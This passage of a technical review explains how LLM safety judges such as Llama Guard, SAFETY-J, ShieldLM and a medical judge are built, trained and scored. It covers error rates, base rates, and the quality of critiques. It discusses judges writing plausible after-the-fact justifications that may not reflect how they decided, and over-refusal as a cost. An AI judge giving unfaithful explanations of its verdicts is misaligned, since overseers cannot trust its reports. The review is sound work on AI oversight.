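# Specialised safety judges for language model outputs and the human review of their critiques

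## What a safety judge decides and how its errors are counted

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write far more text each day than people could check. A safety judge is a model that does part of this checking by deciding whether another model's output breaks a stated safety standard. The standard may come from a company's rules, the law or a profession. Most recent safety judges are language models themselves, and some give written reasons for their decisions.

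Suppose a user with a bad back asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can take, and the chatbot replies that two grams every six hours is fine. That makes eight grams a day, twice the usual adult maximum of four, and enough to damage the liver. A safety judge for medical advice ought to catch this reply, even though it is polite and contains no word that anyone would think to ban.

### What goes in and what comes out

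To decide this case, a judge needs the user's request, the chatbot's response, any relevant context, and a policy, which is the set of written rules it applies. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's judge of the same name, whose input has much the same parts: numbered and described categories of violation, an instruction to assess either the user or the chatbot, the conversation, and the required form of the answer. The judge's output starts with "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories that the text violates. This decision is called the verdict, and the written reason for it, if the judge gives one, is called the critique.

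A verdict is correct or incorrect only relative to a policy. Llama Guard's original six categories include violence, sexual content, illegal weapons and self-harm, but none covers mistaken medical advice, so "safe" is the correct verdict on the eight-gram reply under those rules. Inan and colleagues trained the model to apply only the categories it is given. In some training examples, they deleted the violated category from the rules and changed the label to "safe".

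Context can reverse a verdict too. Four grams of paracetamol a day is a standard answer for a healthy adult but may be a bad one for a user who mentioned liver disease ten messages earlier. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a harder example from surgery. Patients who once received the chemotherapy drug bleomycin can suffer severe lung damage, even years later, from the high oxygen levels that anaesthetists routinely use. An ordinary anaesthetic plan is therefore dangerous for these patients, and a judge that sees the plan without the patient's history cannot detect the danger.

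### What a safety judge is not

A keyword filter would miss the paracetamol reply because it contains none of the listed words. A toxicity filter is more capable but is built to detect a different problem. Perspective API, a free Google service that became the standard tool for measuring toxicity, defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one likely to make people leave a discussion. It would therefore give a courteous recommendation to take an overdose a low toxicity score. It also scored short texts in isolation, without information about who was speaking to whom. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) adds that it read only the first 501 characters.

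A specialised judge and a general model with a policy in its prompt can do the same job, but the specialised judge has had extra training in judging. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* compares them by F1, a score that rewards catching unsafe text and penalises flagging safe text. On a moderation test set from 2022, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard judge scored 82.9%, against 80.4% for the general model from which OpenAI made it. On ToxicChat, a test set of real chatbot queries, the figures were 79.3% and 76.7%. The extra training therefore added about 2.5 points on each test, but a stronger general model can make up that difference, as gpt-5-thinking did on ToxicChat with 81.0%.

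Helpfulness judges assess whether a reply serves the user. A chatbot that refuses to discuss paracetamol at all is safe but useless. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports safety and usefulness separately, using one set of benchmarks for how often harmful requests succeed and another for how well the model performs ordinary tasks. If the two were combined into a single score, the warmth and detail of the eight-gram reply could offset its danger.

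Safety judges grew out of tools for moderating online comments. One such tool, Perspective API, opened in 2017 and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak; it closes at the end of December 2026. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described OpenAI's classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Such classifiers are not given the policy but infer it from thousands of examples that people have labelled, so changing the policy means retraining them (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). Llama Guard, released in December 2023, took the policy as part of its input and treated the user's messages and the chatbot's as separate tasks. Meta built it from a small Llama 2 model and 13,997 labelled examples, a quarter of which were held back for testing, and released it for anyone to adapt.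 Some later judges also explain their verdicts. SAFETY-J (2024) writes a critique with each verdict, and gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) reasons from a policy that the developer supplies.

### Three jobs, with different costs of error

Researchers use safety judges to score benchmarks by sending harmful requests to a model and having the judge count the unsafe replies. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a general OpenAI model, as the judge and reported that their training method cut the success rate of harmful requests from 25.4% to 4.9% in the largest model they tested. If the judge passes the eight-gram reply, the chatbot looks safer than it is, and if it flags a correct reply, the chatbot looks less safe. Errors that affect all models equally may leave their ranking unchanged, but this isn't guaranteed. Hartmann and colleagues recount that the ranking of 37 models on a well-known toxicity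 benchmark changed when researchers rescored it with a later version of Perspective API.

Judges also filter training data. In the same project, Zhao and colleagues used a second model, Qwen3-32B, to check the worked answers they planned to train on. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer and a safety label, and they kept an answer only if it passed the required checks and scored at least four out of five for quality. They dropped a prompt after three failed rounds of resampling. If the judge misses an error such as the eight-gram dose, the next model learns it. Wrongly discarding one good answer does almost no harm, but discarding the same kind of answer every time does a lot. Perspective API flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, and according to Hartmann and colleagues, models trained on its filtered text understood the communities concerned less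 well. A medical filter that flagged every mention of a dose would leave a model little sound dosing advice to learn from.

Screening live traffic is the job with the most immediate consequences. A judge that does this is called a guardrail model, and its verdict can block a reply, send it back for revision or escalate it to a person. If it misses a harmful reply, the user may follow dangerous advice, such as taking an unsafe dose. A false alarm can leave a sensible question unanswered or give a reviewer a pointless case. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail for Taiwanese language use, reports that false alarms in deployment hurt users' experience and raised maintenance costs. Guardrails also need to be fast. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers that pick out anything possibly relevant, then gives only that material to a slower judge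 that reasons about the policy. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing power in some of its launches.

Giving one judge two of these jobs can also hide its errors. A judge that misses bad doses would let them into the training data and then approve them in the trained model's replies. Hartmann and colleagues document this loop for Perspective API, which supplied labels, filtered text and then graded the resulting models, so its errors were hidden in both the training data and the evaluation.

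### The four outcomes

To count a judge's errors, testers compare its verdicts with reference labels, each usually the majority vote of several people. These labels also contain mistakes. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), for example, clinicians who rated chatbot replies about mental health agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. If the reference label is taken as correct and "positive" means "judged unsafe", every verdict is a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative.

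| | Reference label: unsafe | Reference label: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict: unsafe** | True positive (TP): the judge flags the eight-gram reply | False positive (FP): the judge flags a correct four-gram reply |
| **Verdict: safe** | False negative (FN): the judge passes the eight-gram reply | True negative (TN): the judge passes a correct four-gram reply |

Four proportions follow from these counts:

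- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of unsafe outputs that the judge flags: TP / (TP + FN).
- Specificity is the share of safe outputs that it passes: TN / (TN + FP). The false-positive rate is one minus specificity.
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really are unsafe: TP / (TP + FP).
- The base rate is the share of all outputs that are unsafe before any judging: (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).

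Llama Guard's score for a reply is the probability it gives to "unsafe" as the first word of its answer, and an operator can choose the score at which a reply counts as unsafe. Lowering this threshold increases sensitivity, because the judge catches more unsafe replies, but reduces specificity, because it also blocks more safe ones.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure of a judge when harm is rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled. A judge that passed every prompt would be 99.96% accurate on that category, with a sensitivity of zero.

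### From sensitivity to precision

Someone who runs a guardrail mostly wants to know how far to trust a flag, and that depends on the base rate. Write π for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Out of N outputs, πN are unsafe, and the judge flags Se × πN of them. The other (1 − π)N are safe, and the judge wrongly flags (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)N. Precision is the first number of flags divided by the sum of both, and N cancels:

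precision = (Se × π) / (Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π))

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of models that monitor other models for unethical actions, uses this formula to restate results at a realistic base rate. Suppose 1% of 10,000 replies about medicines are unsafe, and a judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The judge flags 95 of the 100 unsafe replies and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Its precision is therefore 95 / 590, or 16%, even though it classifies 95% of both safe and unsafe replies correctly.

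Better sensitivity barely improves precision, which would rise only to 17% if the judge caught all 100 unsafe replies. Halving the false-positive rate would raise precision to 28%. This is because the odds that a flagged reply is unsafe equal the odds before judging (here 1 to 99) multiplied by the ratio of sensitivity to the false-positive rate (here 19). For a flagged reply to be as likely unsafe as safe, that ratio would have to be 99, which at 95% sensitivity requires a false-positive rate just under 1%.

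Many real base rates are even lower. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, and compared detecting them to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. At that base rate, the judge above would have a precision of about 1%.

Test sets hide the effect of a low base rate because they include a large share of unsafe material. In the benchmark for guardrail models from *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 45% of the final responses are unsafe. The best judge missed 10.6% of those and wrongly flagged 14.8% of the safe ones, giving a precision of 83%. At a base rate of 1%, the same error rates would give a precision of 6%. This figure is more an illustration than a forecast, because everyday traffic also differs in kind from test material and the error rates would shift. If the error rates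 did hold, a benchmark could still show which judge is better. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that detect false citations, notes that the base rate changes the share of flags that are correct but not the ranking of the tools. At base rates of 1% to 2%, even its best tool raised four or five false alarms for every correct flag.

### Agreement beyond chance

Reports on judges often give Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The raters may be two people, or a judge and the reference labels. The formula is κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains that the denominator is the largest possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement,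 and 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance.

For the 10,000 replies, the judge and the reference labels agree on 95 + 9,405 cases, so Po is 0.95. The judge calls 5.9% of replies unsafe and the reference labels 1%, so the agreement expected by chance, Pe, is 0.059 × 0.01 + 0.941 × 0.99, or about 0.93. This gives a kappa of 0.26. On a set where half the replies are unsafe, the same judge would have a Pe of 0.5 and a kappa of 0.90, so kappa is hard to interpret without the base rate of unsafe replies.

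### Right verdict, wrong reason

All these measures score verdicts, and a verdict can be right for the wrong reason. Suppose the judge flags the eight-gram reply with the critique that chatbots should never discuss medicines. This counts as a true positive, but the judge has not detected the wrong dose and would flag the correct four-gram reply as well. If a developer uses the critique to revise the reply, the revision will remove the advice instead of correcting the dose.

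Judges seem to be worse at giving reasons than at reaching verdicts. The best judge in the tests by Wu and colleagues scored 86% F1 on final responses, but the evidence it cited had a word overlap of only about 14% with the reference passages. Some of this gap comes from using word overlap as the measure, because a judge loses points for paraphrasing the right passage.

A critique can support its verdict and still be poor, because the verdict may be wrong. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, people read critiques that accompanied wrong verdicts. They could infer the wrong verdict from 87% of these critiques and the correct one from 2%. A reviewer who checked only whether each critique supported its verdict would have approved most of these errors.

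A stricter test checks the judge's reason against a known fault. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) planted an error in one of two answers and counted a judge's reason as correct only if it named that error. Judges scored zero for saying only that the other answer was more accurate, or for citing a different flaw instead. By this standard, the critique of the paracetamol reply has to mention the excessive dose.

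Even a critique that passes review may not describe how the judge reached its verdict. Clegg and colleagues warn that models often write such reasons after the fact. In their trial system, a model explained one of its scores as the number of matched risks divided by the total number of risks, but they could not be sure it had done that arithmetic. A tester can partly check a critique that cites the dose by changing the dose to four grams and running the judge again. If the verdict is still "unsafe", the dose did not decide it.

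## Training a judge to explain its verdicts

A judge learns to write critiques from examples, so its developers need thousands of verdicts with reasons attached. People can label a reply as safe or unsafe fairly quickly, but they take far longer to write a paragraph explaining the label. Developers therefore often have people supply the labels and a large language model supply the reasons. *SAFETY-J* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents an early judge of the same name that was trained this way and works in English and Chinese. The models behind it are long out of date, but its developers published the data sources, prompts and tests, so readers can see exactly what work was done by people and what by models.

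### Labels from people, reasons from models

Liu and colleagues collected 19,030 user queries, each paired with a chatbot's response. They took 7,667 pairs in English from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and 5,000 in Chinese from CValues, a similar dataset. Another 2,000, half in each language, came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary requests, so that the judge would also see conversations unrelated to safety. The last 4,363 were in Chinese and covered subjects such as politics, which the public datasets left out. Qwen and ChatGPT generated these from sample exchanges and from written rules in OPO, a collection that includes Chinese laws.

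Three experts then labelled the responses or checked their existing labels. They disagreed on about 13% of the responses, and the majority decided the final label. If that rate holds for the whole set, one of the three experts disagreed with the final label on roughly 2,500 responses. The judge can't learn which labels were contested, because the training data doesn't mark them.

Next, Llama3-70B wrote critiques for the English examples and Qwen-72B-Chat for the Chinese ones. The prompt gave the model the query, the response and the label, and told it to make its analysis agree with the label. The team did this twice, the second time adding a long sample critique annotated by an expert and asking for as much detail as possible. The sample was about a chatbot that told a user it was fine to keep a large quantity of fireworks at home. It praised the reply for mentioning safety rules but criticised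 it for not warning that storing so many might be illegal.

In their data summary, Liu and colleagues mark all these critiques as written by a model and reviewed by people, but the review they describe is much narrower than that suggests. They removed the roughly 3% of examples whose critique contradicted the label or broke the required format. They don't mention anyone correcting false statements or rewriting weak arguments, and a critique that reached the right label by misquoting the law would have passed the checks they describe.

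The team used these examples to fine-tune InternLM2-7B-Chat, a model with seven billion parameters, to output the label and then the critique. Training on the short critiques produced the first version of SAFETY-J, and training on the detailed ones produced the second.

### Scoring a critique claim by claim

To improve the critiques further without paying people to read them, the team needed an automatic way to tell a good one from a bad one. They adapted a method from Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, which splits a critique into atomic claims, the smallest statements that make sense alone. It then computes three numbers:

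- Precision is the share of claims in the judge's critique that are factual.
- Recall is the share of claims in a reference critique that the judge's critique also states or implies.
- F1 combines them: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision and recall have the same names as the measures for verdicts, but here they count claims instead of outputs.

Suppose a judge's critique of the chatbot reply that allowed two grams of paracetamol every six hours makes four claims: the reply allows eight grams a day, the usual adult maximum is four, an overdose can damage the liver, and the reply recommends taking the tablets with alcohol. The last claim is false, so precision is 3/4, or 0.75. The reference critique makes five claims: the reply allows two grams every six hours, this adds up to eight grams a day, the maximum is four, an overdose can damage the liver, and anyone who has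 taken that much needs medical help at once. The judge's critique covers the middle three, so recall is 3/5, or 0.60, and F1 is 0.67.

Every claim counts the same in this calculation. A critique that covered everything in the reference except the four-gram maximum would have a recall of 0.80, even though it left out the fact that makes the reply dangerous.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions and flawed answers, none of them about safety. Two postgraduate students marked each claim and a third checked their work. GPT-4 agreed with these marks 85% to 89% of the time, about as often as another student who marked a sample of 100 claims. The best open models agreed 72% to 80% of the time. The method also penalises brevity. Critiques written by people contained 3.3 claims on average, against 8.1 for those written by models. In a ranking of critique writers, people had the highest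 precision, at 83%, but their recall was 61%, which put their F1 below that of GPT-3.5.

Experts wrote SAFETY-J's references, which makes them better than the GPT-4 references Sun and colleagues used, but SAFETY-J's check on precision is weaker. In the original method, the scoring model could also see a correct answer to the question, and removing this lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about three points on human critiques and six on model critiques. SAFETY-J's scoring model, Qwen-72B-Chat, saw only the conversation and the claim. It was told to call a claim correct if the chatbot's response mentioned it and incorrect otherwise. A model following that rule literally would approve the claim that two grams every six hours is fine, because it appears in the reply, and reject the four-gram maximum, because it doesn't. Qwen can't have applied the rule that strictly, since it approved about 90% of the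 claims in critiques full of statements about harm, so it is unclear what standard it used.

### Learning from better and worse critiques

With a score available, Liu and colleagues could train the judge on preferences. They used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model two outputs for the same input, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. Each round went as follows:

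1. Score the existing versions of the judge on 300 validation examples and pick the best two.
2. Have both write critiques for the training examples.
3. Treat every critique from the higher-scoring version as chosen and every critique from the other as rejected.
4. Train the higher-scoring version on these pairs to produce a new one.

Three rounds produced the third, fourth and fifth versions of the judge. Step 3 is crude because it compares whole versions instead of individual critiques. If the weaker version wrote the better critique of a reply, the training still pushed the judge away from that critique.

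People therefore did quite different amounts of work at different stages:

| Stage | What models did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Nothing described | Three experts labelled responses or checked existing labels |
| Training critiques | Llama3-70B and Qwen-72B-Chat wrote them from the known label | An expert annotated one sample critique; the only review described is the 3% filter |
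| Reference critiques for validation and testing | Qwen-72B-Chat split them into claims | Experts wrote them, and other experts reviewed the claims |
| Scores and preference pairs | Qwen-72B-Chat scored each claim | Nothing described |

The judge thus learned from critiques written by models and was tested against critiques written by humans. Even the human critiques vary in quality. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a reply in an argument about slavery is labelled safe, but the critique concludes that it lacks sensitivity and historical understanding. A reader who saw only the critique would probably guess that the reply was labelled unsafe.

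### How well SAFETY-J worked

Across five test sets, SAFETY-J's verdicts matched the human labels 84.1% of the time on average, against 77.6% for GPT-4o and 71.8% for the model it started from. The larger version of ShieldLM, a judge that Zhang, Lu and colleagues described in *ShieldLM* (2024), came second at 78.8%.

Much of this lead comes from one test set, WildSafety, where SAFETY-J scored 92.2% and GPT-4o 80.3%. Liu and colleagues built that set and had it labelled by a process similar to the one for their training data, so a judge may score higher on it by learning their experts' particular standards. Without WildSafety, SAFETY-J averages about 82% and GPT-4o about 77%. This is still a clear lead for a small model, although GPT-4o was only prompted, not trained on these labels.

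Preference training changed the verdicts less than the critiques. Accuracy moved by no more than about half a point on three of the five sets. It rose from 70.1% to 71.4% on DiaSafety, a set of conversations mostly from Reddit, and from 68.0% to 74.0% on Flames, a set of Chinese queries designed to provoke bad answers.

The critique scores below are averages over individual critiques, which is why F1 doesn't follow exactly from the precision and recall beside it.

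| Judge | English precision | English recall | English F1 | Chinese precision | Chinese recall | Chinese F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY-J | 90.2 | 70.7 | 76.0 | 91.3 | 76.6 | 80.0 |
| ShieldLM (7B) | 90.5 | 67.4 | 73.4 | 92.1 | 62.8 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.3 | 61.3 | 67.2 | 93.4 | 69.0 | 74.4 |

SAFETY-J's advantage over ShieldLM is entirely in recall, probably partly because of the length of its critiques. Recall in English rose most between the first and second versions, when the training critiques became more detailed. In one published example, the critique grew from three sentences in the first version to four paragraphs in the fifth. A longer critique is more likely to cover a reference claim, and the check on precision is so loose that adding more carries little risk of lowering the score. People who have to read hundreds of critiques might well prefer shorter ones.

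A more practical experiment tested whether the critiques help a chatbot fix its replies. Qwen-14B-Chat answered 100 queries from Flames, and experts judged 42 of the answers safe. Qwen then revised its answers using a judge's critiques. After revision, 61 answers were safe with critiques from SAFETY-J's first version, 78 with critiques from its fifth version, and 51 with critiques from ShieldLM. This is the best evidence that the later critiques are more useful, because it doesn't depend on claim scores. However, the experiment measured only safety, so replacing a flawed answer with a refusal would count as a success. It also had no condition in which Qwen tried again without a critique, so the second attempt alone may account for some of the rise from 42.

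In another test, experts wrote 100 exchanges, each governed by one of 100 rules from OPO. In one, a parent wants to take a ten-year-old out of school and a chatbot says this is okay. The relevant rule is the article of Chinese law that makes schooling compulsory. SAFETY-J's accuracy was 0.59 without the rule and 0.88 with it. The 7B version of ShieldLM went from 0.56 to 0.69 and the 14B version from 0.50 to 0.57. SAFETY-J may have had an advantage because some of its training examples also came from OPO rules, but familiarity clearly wasn't enough by itself, given its low accuracy without the rule. The test also gave the judge the right rule each time, and in practice that rule would have to be found first.

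Liu and colleagues acknowledge two main limits. SAFETY-J may fail when a verdict depends on professional knowledge, such as whether specialised legal advice is accurate or an engineering process is safe. It also handles only a single query and response, not a longer conversation. They suggest collecting specialist data and retrieving relevant documents. Developers of medical judges have tried more specialised training.

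### When the same model writes and marks

Qwen-72B-Chat wrote SAFETY-J's Chinese training critiques and later scored the critiques that SAFETY-J produced, so the scores could miss errors that Qwen makes consistently. If Qwen gets a Chinese law wrong, the error enters the training critiques, SAFETY-J learns it, and Qwen marks the resulting claim as factual. The scores also determined which critiques were preferred in preference training, which may have strengthened such errors. Qwen might also give higher scores to its own style of argument, which SAFETY-J had learned to imitate. A smaller Qwen model wrote the responses in the Chinese critique test, though not the queries or the human references.

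The results don't settle whether this inflated the scores. SAFETY-J's lead over the 7B ShieldLM suggests favouritism, since it is 10.5 points of F1 in Chinese, where Qwen wrote the training critiques, and only 2.6 in English, where Llama did. Its lead over GPT-4o suggests the opposite, since it is smaller in Chinese (5.6 points) than in English (8.8). Having people score a few hundred claims would have given a much better answer, as it did for GPT-4 in the work of Sun and colleagues, who didn't test Qwen. The human reference critiques help with recall because they set out what a critique should cover, but they don't stop Qwen from marking a false claim as true.

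### ShieldLM and disputed cases

ShieldLM uses much the same method but handles disagreement differently. Zhang and colleagues collected 14,387 query-response pairs in English and Chinese, and annotators could label a response safe, unsafe or controversial. For each controversial response, the annotator also wrote a strict rule that would make it unsafe and a loose rule that would make it safe. In one example, a chatbot is asked whether it would kill one person to save five, and it answers yes. The loose rule allows a reasonable answer to a moral dilemma, while the strict rule says the chatbot should have refused to answer.

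The judge trained on both the strict and loose versions of the rules, often with irrelevant rules mixed in, so that it had to work out which rule applied. On the team's own test set, it followed strict rules 93.4% of the time and loose rules 88.6%. GPT-4 followed loose rules almost as well, at 87.1%, but strict ones only 50.0% of the time. Recording a dispute between annotators as two rules seems better than settling it by majority vote, at least when the dispute is about standards. It wouldn't help if one annotator had misread the response. Most training examples had only one annotator, so they weren't checked for disagreement. Three people labelled each test example and agreed about 78% of the time.

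As with SAFETY-J, a model wrote the reasons after seeing the label. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 and checked 200 of its analyses by hand, finding 94.5% reasonable and 98.0% consistent with the label. These figures are better evidence of quality than SAFETY-J's 3% filter. But on a sample of BeaverTails, GPT-4's own verdicts had matched the human labels only 65.1% of the time, so it could evidently write a reasonable defence of many labels it wouldn't have chosen.

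ShieldLM reached 89.3% accuracy on its developers' test set, compared with 79.2% for GPT-4, and beat GPT-4 by smaller margins on three outside test sets. Zhang and colleagues report that ShieldLM may be unable to tell whether a legal provision in a response is correct or a biological procedure is safe. SAFETY-J shares this weakness.

### Should the reason come before the label?

Both judges state the verdict first and explain it afterwards. This may seem backwards, since people usually hope to think before they decide. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends only on what came before. Write x for the exchange, y for the verdict and c for the critique. A judge that gives its label first generates them with probability

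P(y | x) × P(c | x, y)

and a judge that gives its reason first with probability

P(c | x) × P(y | x, c).

If the judge writes its verdict before its critique, the critique can't affect the verdict. If it writes the critique first, the critique can lead it to the right verdict or mislead it, depending on how good the critique is.

Both teams tried the two orders and also trained without critiques. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, across their test sets.

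| Change to training | SAFETY-J (first version) | ShieldLM |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the critiques | −0.4 to −3.7 | −3.7 to −5.3 |
| Put the critique before the label | −0.2 to −6.2 | −3.5 to −15.6 |

Leaving out the critiques made both judges worse. A critique that follows the label can't change it, so the benefit must come during training. Predicting the reasons probably forces the model to represent details of the exchange that it could ignore if it only had to predict a one-word label. Some later judges use critiques only in training. CoLaGuard, the judge in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), first learns from written reasons, then compresses that reasoning into internal steps and writes none of it when judging.

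Putting the reason first also hurt performance, but unevenly. Both judges did worst on DiaSafety. On its other four sets, SAFETY-J lost only 0.9 points on average, and on three of them it still did better than with no critiques at all. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their base model couldn't fully learn from GPT-4's analyses and was then misled by its own poor imitations of them. This may have been made worse because the training critiques were written with the correct label already known. A judge in training always saw a critique that pointed to the correct label, so it could learn to trust whatever the critique implied. In use, it had to write the critique without knowing the label, and a mistake in the first sentence could carry through to the verdict.

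Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because nobody has to write the critiques in advance. The judge writes its own reasoning and verdict, and earns a reward if the verdict is right. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B Llama model this way to judge whether passages of text were safe. The model made 16 attempts at each passage, reasoning briefly before each verdict, and received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Its score on validation examples rose from near chance to about 94% within roughly 100 training steps.

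That result is weaker evidence about order than it seems. The labels came from a larger Llama model, and Tan and colleagues kept only passages on which it gave the same verdict eight times out of eight, which excluded borderline cases. They also didn't train a version that gave its label first. Neither did Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), who trained a general judge of answer quality in *CompassJudger-2*. They had a larger model reason through several judgments of each example, discarded those with the wrong answer, and added a reward for the correct final verdict. Their 7B judge averaged 72.1 across four benchmarks, against 57.3 for the model it started from. Reasoning, better data and the new training objective could each explain part of that gain.

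Studies that do isolate the effect of reasoning disagree. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) compared judges trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, with judges trained on labels alone. The reasoning judges did better, especially on harder test sets, and they learned by imitating written examples, without reinforcement learning. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by training the same 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model with and without reasoning, using the same 127,465 examples and the same training schedule. Average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it. In a second, smaller model of a different design, reasoning lowered the score by seven points.

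The difficulty of the cases may explain much of this disagreement. Na points out that common benchmarks consist mostly of short questions, such as whether a request is harmful, and that reasoning should help more when a policy has several steps or combines several rules. A test in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which describes a judge from Alibaba, supports this. When the researchers introduced new rules for online shopping, a general Qwen model scored 0.49 F1 if it answered at once and 0.92 if it reasoned first. The Alibaba judge, which had been trained on many examples of changing rules, scored 0.91 without reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems to help much less once a judge has been trained on the kind of decision it faces.

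A guardrail model usually has to keep false positives very rare, and F1 doesn't measure performance under that constraint. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning can reduce the share of unsafe text caught when false positives must be rare, even when it improves overall accuracy. At a 1% false-positive rate, Na found that a small classifier that wrote no reasons caught 44.8% of harmful items, while a reasoning judge caught only 10.1%. If 1% of traffic were harmful, precision would be 31% for the classifier and 9% for the reasoning judge. The likely cause is that a judge that has just argued for a verdict gives it a probability close to 0 or 1, which makes doubtful cases hard to rank. The two models also differ in size and design, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

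For a guardrail with a settled policy, the label-first order looks like the better default. The judge gives its verdict in the first word, and the operator can ask for the explanation only when someone will read it. Alibaba's judge works this way. A reason-first judge makes more sense for unfamiliar or complicated rules, if the operator can accept the delay.

### Whether a critique shows why the judge decided

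For SAFETY-J and most of ShieldLM's examples, the annotators recorded a label but not their reasons, and a model that had played no part in the decision then wrote a critique to fit the label. Such a critique can't be a record of how anyone reached the label. Suppose an expert marked the eight-gram reply unsafe because of the dose, and the model, given the label but not the reason, wrote that the chatbot should have told the user to see a doctor. The critique passes the filter because it agrees with the label and is in the right format. The judge then learns to give that reason for similar replies, whatever features it uses to recognise them.

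Zhang and colleagues say ShieldLM's analyses give a meaningful interpretation of how it reaches its decisions. Their evidence is a manual check in which reviewers found most of 200 analyses reasonable and consistent with the verdict and rules. But a plausible explanation made up after the verdict would pass the same check. A more revealing test would be to make the judge start with the opposite label and see what it writes next. If it writes an equally fluent justification for the wrong label, readers can learn very little from its critiques about why it chose the right one.

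Putting the reason before the verdict doesn't guarantee an honest account either. When Na had a reasoning judge redo its reasoning several times and took the majority verdict, the verdict changed for only 5% of inputs. Na also trained a simple classifier to read the verdict from the model's internal state at the end of the reasoning, and it was just as confident when applied near the beginning. The judge appears to have settled on a verdict before it wrote the argument. This was a small model trained partly on reasoning that supported a known verdict, so a judge trained by reinforcement learning on harder cases might depend more on what it writes.

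Newer designs try to make the reasoning less one-sided or faster to produce. ARBITER, an 8B judge described in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), sets out a safe and an unsafe reading of a prompt before choosing between them, so it must at least consider the case against its verdict. It is trained on reasoning it generated itself instead of a larger model's. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) compress the same kind of comparison into internal representations, which makes judging about 19 times faster. These are turned back into text when someone asks for an explanation. They report that the reconstructed text closely resembles the reasoning of the model that taught the judge. This shows that the judge can reproduce its teacher's explanation, but not that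 it reached its verdict for the same reasons.

The critiques are still useful. SAFETY-J's critiques nearly doubled the number of safe answers in the correction test. Correcting a reply requires an accurate account of its fault, which a critique can give without describing the judge's inner workings. A reviewer can likewise treat a critique as a claim about the reply and check it against the reply itself and the relevant rule or medical fact. The critique is much weaker evidence about how the judge will treat the next case.

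## Building a judge for one profession: the medical case

LingSante MedGuard, which appeared in November 2026, is an attempt to give a safety judge the medical knowledge that SAFETY-J and ShieldLM lack. In the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), Li, Tian and colleagues describe versions with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters (4B, 9B and 27B), all built on Qwen3.5, a family of general-purpose models. They released their test set but not the judge or its training data.

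### One reply, three standards

MedGuard takes three inputs: a chatbot's response (r), the context (c) and a scope (s). The context can include the user's question, the patient's history, scans, laboratory reports and medical evidence. The scope names the area to assess and the criteria to apply, so it plays the part of the policy. The judge, G, returns a verdict and a written reason:

(verdict, reason) = G(r, c, s)

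Li and colleagues divide the criteria into three areas. Medical safety covers whether following the reply could harm a patient or delay their care. Compliance covers laws, professional rules and the policies of hospitals or platforms, such as a ban on prescribing without authority. Ethics covers the rights and welfare of those affected, including consent, confidentiality and fair treatment.

A reply can pass one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells the user with the bad back that the daily maximum of paracetamol is four grams, but also claims to be a doctor. The reply passes on medical safety but fails on compliance, which covers impersonating health professionals. If the chatbot added that people of the user's nationality tend to exaggerate pain, the reply would also fail on ethics.

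In one published example, a user asks about disclosing patient information without consent. The reply gives sensible advice on confidentiality, but tells doctors dealing with a reportable infectious disease to "hold the report until consent is obtained". Following that advice would break the law where reporting is required. The untrained 4B Qwen model passed the reply, while the 4B MedGuard flagged it and identified the advice that made it unsafe. Li and colleagues chose this example because MedGuard was right and the untrained model was wrong, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

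A "safe" verdict covers only the stated scope. In MedGuard's training examples on drug interactions, a drug counts as safe if the records show no interaction with what the patient already takes. It could still be the wrong drug for the illness. An operator who cares about all three areas needs a verdict on each.

### Two errors and the checks that find them

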